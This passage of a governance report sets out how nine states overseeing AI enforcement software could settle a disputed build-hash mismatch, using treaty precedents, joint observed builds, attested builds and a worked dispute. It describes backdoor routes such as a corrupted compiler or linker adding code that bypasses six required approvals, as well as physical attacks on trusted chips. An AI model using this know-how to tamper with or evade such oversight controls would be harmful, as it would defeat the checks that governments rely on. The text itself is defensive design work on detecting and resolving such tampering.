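A time-limited hold can avoid both problems, depending on its terms. The UN Security Council committee that decides on sanctions against people linked to ISIL and Al-Qaida uses such holds. Under its *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), any member can put a proposal on hold but has to give reasons and report its progress after three months. Unless a resolution sets a different limit, the hold ends after six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances. The committee then treats the proposal as approved unless a member has objected.

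Members can use these holds strategically. In March 2019, China placed one on a proposal to sanction Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistan-based militant group, an hour before the deadline. According to *The Wire*, China gave no grounds, and the hold could delay a decision by six months. China released the hold that May, after a decade of opposing sanctions on Azhar. Zheng, in the *South China Morning Post*, cites analysts who thought China did so because it feared diplomatic isolation, though some also credited a change in the proposal's wording.

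The time limit did little in that committee because it decides by consensus, so a member whose hold is about to end can object instead. The nine states should not let one government turn a temporary hold into a permanent objection. They also should not approve a disputed binary automatically when a hold ends, or the owner of a backdoor would only have to wait. The limit should apply to the suspension of services, and the binary should stay out of use until the mismatch is explained.

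A state that does not report on a rebuild should count as absent, never as a match. In the UN committee, by contrast, a proposal passes if nobody objects in time. The sealed commitments already described would also make it harder for a state to stay silent about a mismatch, because it must commit either to the hash it really obtained, which will reveal the mismatch, or to a false one.

To discourage states from falsely reporting a match, each could publish the hash of its build machine's image along with its result. If another state later reported a mismatch, any state that had reported a match would have to hand over an image with the hash it published, so that others could repeat its build. A state that had falsely claimed to reproduce a tampered binary would need an image that builds that binary from clean source, so it would be handing over the corrupted build tool.

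### Filtering abusive complaints

The closest precedent for letting one suspicious state act is the challenge inspection under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires a three-quarter majority of all the council's members, and the council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The two states in the dispute cannot vote, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspection.

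Three-quarters of nine states is 6.75, so dismissing a complaint would take seven votes. If one state accused another, the remaining seven would all have to agree. Four allies could not dismiss a complaint against one of themselves. But any one of them could block the dismissal of an ally's invented complaint, so the suspension also needs a time limit.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours. A similar threshold among the nine states would be six votes, so four allies could block any complaint against one of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, models its challenge inspections on those of the chemical weapons treaty but requires consensus in its Executive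 Council. One member could then prevent an inspection, so the draft reverses the feature of the chemical weapons treaty that is most useful to the nine states.

Nobody knows how well the chemical weapons filter works, because no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have asked the OPCW for other kinds of investigation instead, so the absence of abusive requests may mean only that the procedure is politically difficult to use.

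The convention also requires evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* says that a request must identify the state and site, the provisions at issue, the nature and circumstances of the suspected violation, and the information behind the suspicion. For the nine states, a complaint about a mismatch should include:

- the software version, the attested hash and the hash that the state obtained
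- a complete image of its build machine and the exact commands it used
- the results of repeated builds from a clean copy of that image
- the result of rebuilding the previous version with the same tools
- the earliest file that differs, if the state has found it

Other states can test a reported mismatch far more easily than a suspicion about a chemical plant. By repeating the build, they can expose a state that made up a number, but not one that built a faulty compiler to produce a real mismatch.

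The complaining state may have to reveal a second compiler that it had kept secret. It can use AI to build a replacement cheaply, but other states could now study the revealed one and prepare an attack on it.

Both treaties allow penalties for abusive inspection requests. The chemical weapons council can consider charging the requesting state for the inspection, and the test-ban council can suspend a state's right to request more. The nine states should punish only proven fabrication. If the probability of tampering after a mismatch is 0.5%, about 199 of every 200 honest complaints will have a harmless cause, and penalizing mistakes would discourage governments from reporting mismatches.

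### A possible interim rule

The following rule is an inference from these precedents and from the stopping calculation. Its five-day limit comes from the draft AI treaty, which gives an accused state that long to explain itself. The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days, but the draft shortens this because digital developments spread quickly.

1. A new release with an unexplained mismatch does not go live. The last version that every state matched keeps running, and five governments can extend its authorisation.
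2. If the attested hash of the running software matches no approved version, the guards disconnect the cable and the operators stop everything at once, without a vote.
3. If one state submits a documented mismatch in the running software, the guards disconnect the cable for up to five days. Work that the states have already approved continues inside the data centre.
4. Two states from different blocs repeat the build within 24 hours. If neither gets the reported hash, the suspension ends. It also ends if seven states vote to dismiss the complaint as abusive, with neither party to the dispute voting.
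5. The suspension ends early if investigators correct the suspected cause, using tools that neither side supplied, and obtain the hash of the deployed binary.
6. If the mismatch is still unexplained after five days, the states return to the latest earlier version that passes the same test and has no known serious flaw. If there is none, they stop everything until the final ruling.

The fifth step prevents a single dishonest state from using a faulty compiler to force a long shutdown, because the others can replace that compiler with an unrelated one and show that the software matches. If instead the shared compiler is corrupted, a clean replacement will reproduce the mismatch and the suspension will continue.

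Four allies could still suspend new authorisations for 20 days by taking turns to complain. The states should therefore count allies as one state, as in the threshold rule, and allow each alliance or unallied state one suspension per version unless it produces new evidence. With four releases a year, a hostile alliance could then suspend new authorisations for at most 20 days a year by inventing mismatches.

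## How the states can settle a disputed mismatch

The interim measures limit the damage from a mismatch, but the states still have to decide what caused it and whether the disputed binary can go back into service. A state accused of tampering is unlikely to accept its accuser's findings, so the evidence has to come from tests that both states can check.

There seems to be no published procedure for settling such a dispute between governments. The steps below are inferred mainly from how chemical weapons inspectors handle samples and how Open Skies Treaty members approved one another's cameras. Day 0 is the day of the complaint, and the parties are the complaining state and the state that supplied the disputed binary or tool.

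| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complaint (day 0) | The complaining state's build record, logs, machine image and binary, and a copy of the deployed binary | A case file held by all nine states, with a signed list of hashes |
| 2. Repetition (days 1 to 3) | The case file | Two signed hashes from each state, one obtained with the complaining state's image and one with its own |
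| 3. Joint build (days 4 and 5) | The agreed source, two sets of tools and machines drawn by lot | A binary and a log from each machine |
| 4. Technical report (by day 15) | All the results and the parties' comments | A signed account of the facts, with any dissent attached |
| 5. Ruling (by day 20) | The report | One of five rulings, each with fixed consequences |

The dispute can end at any step if the states find an explanation that passes the tests already described. Once every state has a copy of the case file, nobody can replace part of it without the others noticing.

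### How chemical weapons inspectors share a sample

The second step has a close precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* assumes that an inspected state may distrust the inspectors' laboratory. The state's own representatives normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion or a duplicate. If the sample needs off-site analysis, at least two laboratories must test it. The head of the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, chooses these laboratories from a list approved in advance. The final report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods.

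The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes how inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site, and set aside five for outside laboratories. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must keep passing regular proficiency tests to stay on the approved list. The nine states could use the planted binaries that expose copiers as their own proficiency test, and might count a laboratory's results only if it had passed recently.

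All nine states can test the same binary, and test it again in 20 years, because they can copy it exactly and check each copy by its hash. This makes software easier to share than a chemical sample, which can run out or degrade, and whose portions may differ slightly.

But an exact copy of the complaining state's image also contains any fault in the original. Two states that run it share the same compiler and linker, unlike two chemical laboratories, which use their own instruments. Each state should therefore also build the software with its own image.

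Hardware cannot be copied, so if the mismatch appears only on one machine in the complaining state's laboratory, the state should hand over that machine under seal, as it would a chemical sample. It should have the right to be present when others examine the machine. If it refuses to hand it over, the other states should attribute the mismatch to the complaining state's own error. Otherwise a government could keep producing mismatches that nobody else could investigate.

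### A joint build that all nine states watch

Repetition may leave two groups of states with different hashes, each blaming the other's tools. All nine can then watch the same build.

The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States left in 2020, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty limited the aircraft's cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). Any member could help examine a new type of aircraft before it made these flights.

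The annexes published as the Open Skies Treaty's *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* set out the procedure for inspecting an aircraft. The aircraft's owner gave at least 60 days' notice and supplied photographs and test data. Up to 40 visiting experts, no more than four from any state, could examine the aircraft on the ground for three eight-hour periods. The owner had to open compartments and remove panels where necessary. The owner then flew the aircraft over targets painted with black and white bars, while the visitors watched the crew operate the cameras and handle the film.

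Afterwards, the owner and the visitors measured the sharpness of the images together and wrote a joint report. Members that had stayed away could not reject its conclusions. If the participants could not agree on the report, the aircraft could not make observation flights until they did.

The nine states could adopt most of this. Each would send four experts, for a total of 36. A state that stayed away would lose its right to object, and the states would not use a disputed binary until they agreed.

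They should change the rule on disagreement, though, because it allowed one government to block an aircraft without giving a reason. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) describes how the United States refused to certify a Russian aircraft that September. The other 22 participating countries approved it, and its camera had already been approved for two other Russian aircraft. An American official later said that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. Eight days after refusing, the United States announced that it would certify the aircraft. If one of the nine states will not sign a report, it should have to identify the finding it rejects and propose a test that could prove its objection right. If it does neither, the report should stand without its signature.

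The comparison also fails because nobody can watch a processor compile a program, and a rigged computer can display whatever its owner wants. The Open Skies experts could judge a camera by its pictures because they knew the width of the bars it photographed. Observers of a rebuild can control only what goes into the computer and what comes out, so they need computers that no party could have rigged in advance.

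Suppose each state contributes four ordinary computers to a sealed store, making 36 in total, with 12 using processors from each of three makers, such as Intel, AMD and Loongson. The Loongson machines would run the agreed tools in an emulator. When a dispute arises, the delegations draw two machines from each maker's group, using numbered balls and a drum that they have all inspected.

If four allies had corrupted all 16 of their machines, spread as evenly as possible among the three groups, the chance of drawing six corrupted machines would be about 0.5%, and the chance of drawing at least one would be about 98%. The allies could therefore easily make the results disagree, but would probably fail to produce six identical false results. If the results disagreed, the observers could find the first file that differed and draw more machines.

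A machine that has not been tampered with can still run a corrupted compiler, so the observers should build the software twice on each machine, first with the archived tools in the build record and then with tools rebuilt from source. The second compilers used to rebuild those tools should come from states that are neither parties to the dispute nor allied with either party.

The machines should stay offline and boot from write-once discs whose hashes every delegation has checked. Each delegation should take home a copy of the output. As in the Open Skies examinations, the hosts should list all the equipment that visitors bring in and check that it all leaves with them.

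### Attested builds as extra evidence

A rebuild may fail to produce the same binary even when nobody has cheated, for example because the build is not reproducible or an old tool is no longer available. An attested build gives the states other evidence to check, because a trusted chip signs a record of the original build. That record links the binary to the source and tools used to make it, even if a second build would give different bits.

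Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, put a small observer program inside the protected area of a processor. It works as follows:

1. The chip measures the system image that contains the observer, and starts it.
2. The observer records the hash of the source code and build instructions before any of those instructions run.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it cannot alter the observer's record.
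4. The observer receives the hash of the finished binary, and the chip signs this hash together with the source hash and the measurement of the image.
5. A public log stores the signed record, so that people can find it later and see whether anybody has withdrawn it.

The researchers tested this on 11 programs, including five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. Building all 11 took 1 hour and 34 minutes inside the protected area, compared with 1 hour and 22 minutes outside it. With a stronger sandbox, the builds took 2 hours and 14 minutes. Starting the protected system added about 42 seconds per build.

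*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source tool that makes a more detailed record. It lists the source, every dependency, the compiler and other build tools, and the hash of each output file. An AMD or Intel chip then signs the hash of this record. Anyone with the binary can check, without repeating the build, that the signature is genuine, that the chip was running an approved version of Kettle, and that the hashes agree.

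If the state that supplied the deployed binary had built it with Kettle, the others could compare the signed record with the agreed build record on the first day of a dispute. They might find that the supplier had used a different compiler version. If the two records agreed, tampering on the build machine would be less likely. The compiler itself could still be corrupted, since Kettle records which compiler ran but does not check it for tampering. A signed record can help explain a mismatch, but the states should not accept it in place of a matching rebuild.

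The states would also have to trust the chip's maker, its signing keys and its firmware. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks by the machine's host, which is a serious gap when the host is a government that may be a party to the dispute. AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) that researchers had exposed protected data by attaching a device to the connection between processor and memory. AMD does not plan a fix, because its technology was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of Intel server processors that the attack also affects.

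Hugenroth and colleagues point out that an attested build does not need to keep its data secret, so many such leaks would do no harm. But if the chip's signing key leaked, the states would have to reject every record from the affected chips.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build on protected hardware from several makers, to depend less on any one company. If the outputs are identical, the result is sound as long as at least one maker is trustworthy, even if nobody knows which. This does not work for a build that produces different bits each time, which is when the states would most want extra evidence. The physical attack also affected both AMD and Intel chips, so a host might be able to compromise both in the same way. The nine states should therefore make attested builds in a room that they all guard.

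The nine states would still need reproducible builds if they used attested ones, because somebody has to check the observer program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) requires that program either to be open source and reproducible or to have published binaries. The states should insist on a reproducible one, because a published binary would be another file they had not compiled. Kettle meets this condition, since anyone can rebuild its system image from source. The proof of compilation described in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) would not depend on a chip.

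### A disputed hash in a Philippine election

Good technical evidence may not calm a dispute if officials explain it in conflicting ways, as happened in the Philippines in 2025.

The Philippine election commission hires a company to review the source code of its voting software and then make a "trusted build". According to a column in The Manila Times (2021), this process also generates the hashes that the commission publishes. CNN Philippines' *Comelec prepares trusted build of poll software* (2016) reports that the supplier and the certifier made the build for the 2016 election while commission members supervised. This was similar to an observed joint build, except that the supplier helped run it.

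The day before the May 2025 vote, *Groups raise alarm over ‘uncertified’ automated counting machines software update* (Abalos, 2025) reported that two watchdog groups were demanding an explanation from the commission. A candidate had noticed that the hash on the counting machines differed from the one in the published audit report. The audit covered version 3.4 of the software, but the machines were running version 3.5.

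The commission's spokesman said the two were basically the same software and that the name had changed after the audit, according to Manila Bulletin's *Comelec addresses voting mismatch, other 2025 poll issues* (2025). VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) rated the claim of a mismatch false, relying on the commission's account.

The certifier gave the commission a different explanation. According to GMA News' *Comelec*, it said that it had reviewed version 3.5, but that the published report was out of date and left out changes the supplier had submitted on 28 March. The commission's chairman later told GMA News that version 3.5.0 was version 3.4.0 with adjustments.

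The cause may well have been a clerical error, but the explanations do not agree, because renaming a program is different from changing it. The certifier promised a corrected report that would differ only in the file name, the version number and the hash. Critics would still have had to take the certifier's word for the new hash. If outside experts had rebuilt both versions and compared the files, they could have shown exactly what had changed.

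The commission had faced a similar problem in 2016, when an engineer's correction to a script used in the election changed the script's hash and led to accusations of cheating. According to VERA Files' *Comelec denies cheating in hash code change*, the commission replied that the hashes of the vote-counting machines and the canvassing system had not changed. The nine states could avoid such disputes by approving a new hash before anybody installs even the smallest correction.

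An election dispute is easier to settle in some respects than a disputed mismatch. The Philippines has one commission with the authority to decide, and officials can recount paper ballots if people distrust the software. The nine states have no higher authority to decide for them, and a recount cannot recover stolen weights. The states should therefore agree to issue one joint account of the facts.

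### Who reports and who rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates the people who establish facts from those who judge a government. Inspectors have ten days to write a factual report. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations, and the inspected state can add comments. If the state cannot clear up remaining uncertainties, or the facts suggest a violation, the matter goes to the Executive Council, where governments decide.

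The nine states could appoint a technical panel with one expert from each. Under the convention, a state can object to an inspector in advance, but cannot remove one from an inspection that has already been announced. The same rule would prevent a state in a dispute from rejecting an expert whose findings it feared. Without assigning blame, the panel would report the hash each build produced, where the files first differed, what the differing bytes do, and whether any correction reproduced the deployed binary.

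The nine governments would then choose a ruling, which should need six votes, as deploying software does. They would vote separately on whether to blame a government, with the accused state excluded. If no ruling received six votes, the cause would count as unknown.

| Ruling | Evidence required | What happens to the binary | What the states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by the complaining state | Its build matches once it corrects the error, or nobody else can repeat the mismatch | Returns to service | The complaining state repairs its archive |
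| Flaw in the build record | A specific correction to the record reproduces the binary | Returns once six states match it using the corrected record | All nine review and archive the correction |
| Corrupted shared tool | Unrelated compilers give the same clean version of the tool, and the shared copy adds unauthorised code | Never returns | They replace the tool and rebuild everything made with it |
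| Tampered binary | The binary contains unauthorised code that the agreed source and tools do not produce | Never returns | They replace the keys, check for past releases of the weights and investigate who did it |
| Cause unknown | No explanation reproduces the binary | Never returns | They replace the keys, check for past releases and prepare a new version |

Four allied states could block a ruling that the binary had been tampered with, but this would not return the binary to use. The dispute would end as "cause unknown", so the allies would protect one another only from blame.

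A ruling that the build record was flawed needs particular care, because a dishonest supplier could pass off tampering as a forgotten step. If the supplier claims that the record left out a script, all nine states should read that script as carefully as they read the source code.

Even if tampering is proven, the state that supplied the binary might have been a victim itself. Hugenroth and colleagues cite the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. Intruders altered the company's build server so that it added malicious code to updates, while the source code stayed clean. Investigators discovered the change only when they examined the build machines. A state that supplied a tampered binary should therefore have to open its build machines to inspection.

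Even if the states never find the cause of a mismatch, they can retire the old binary and build another that all of them can reproduce, perhaps by simplifying the source or choosing a different linker. They should replace the keys, which the old binary may have exposed, but nobody should face a penalty. The case file should remain in every archive, and any state should be able to reopen the case with new evidence.

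If the panel proves that the complaining state fabricated its result, that state could lose the right to suspend the software unilaterally for, say, two years.

### One dispute from complaint to ruling

Suppose version 12 of the enforcement software has been running for a year. All nine states matched it using an archived linker that State 3 had compiled. State 7 then rebuilds the linker from its source and gets a different file. Version 12 built with this new linker has a hash ending in 9c, but the chips report one ending in 41.

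On day 0, State 7 submits its build record, logs, machine image and binary. The guards disconnect the cable.

On day 1, State 2 (an ally of State 3) and State 8 (from another bloc) repeat the build with State 7's image. Both get the hash 9c, so State 7 did not invent its result. They get 41 with their own images. By day 3 the other states have obtained the same two hashes and traced the difference to the linker. State 3 says State 7's compiler must have damaged the linker. State 7 suspects State 3 hid something in the archived copy.

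On days 4 and 5, 36 experts watch the joint build on six machines chosen by lot. The archived linker gives 41 on all six. The experts then rebuild the linker from source with second compilers from States 5 and 9, which are not allied to either party. They get 9c every time, so State 7's compiler is not the cause. The mismatch is still unexplained when the five-day suspension ends, so the data centre returns to version 10, which predates State 3's linker and which State 7 can reproduce with its rebuilt tools.

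The panel finds that both versions of the program contain the same instructions for counting approvals but arrange them differently in memory. On day 9, State 3 discovers that it compiled the linker with a setting turned on that it had not recorded. The panel tests this explanation by rebuilding the linker with that setting, again using the compilers from States 5 and 9. The result is identical to the archived linker, and version 12 now has a hash ending in 41.

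| Linker used to build version 12 | Who built version 12 | End of hash |
|---|---|---|
| State 7's rebuilt linker | States 7, 2 and 8 | 9c |
| State 3's archived linker | States 2 and 8 | 41 |
| State 3's archived linker | All nine, in the joint build | 41 |
| Linker rebuilt with neutral compilers | All nine, in the joint build | 9c |
| The same, with the missing setting | The panel | 41 |

The panel reports on day 12. All nine experts sign, and State 7 adds a comment that someone should have rebuilt the linker before the states adopted it. On day 14 the governments rule that the build record was flawed. They add the setting to the record, rebuild the linker and version 12, and return version 12 to service the next day. State 7 faces no penalty, because the archived linker did not match its record. If State 3 had compiled the linker as an attested build, with the setting in its build instructions,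 the other states could have found the omission on day 1.

The dispute would have ended differently if no setting had reproduced the archived linker. If that linker had added code that accepted a secret number in place of six approvals, the states would have ruled that a shared tool was corrupted. They would have recorded the cause as unknown if it had only rearranged the program for no reason anyone could find. In either case, they could have replaced the keys and approved the 9c version, which every state could already build without State 3's linker.
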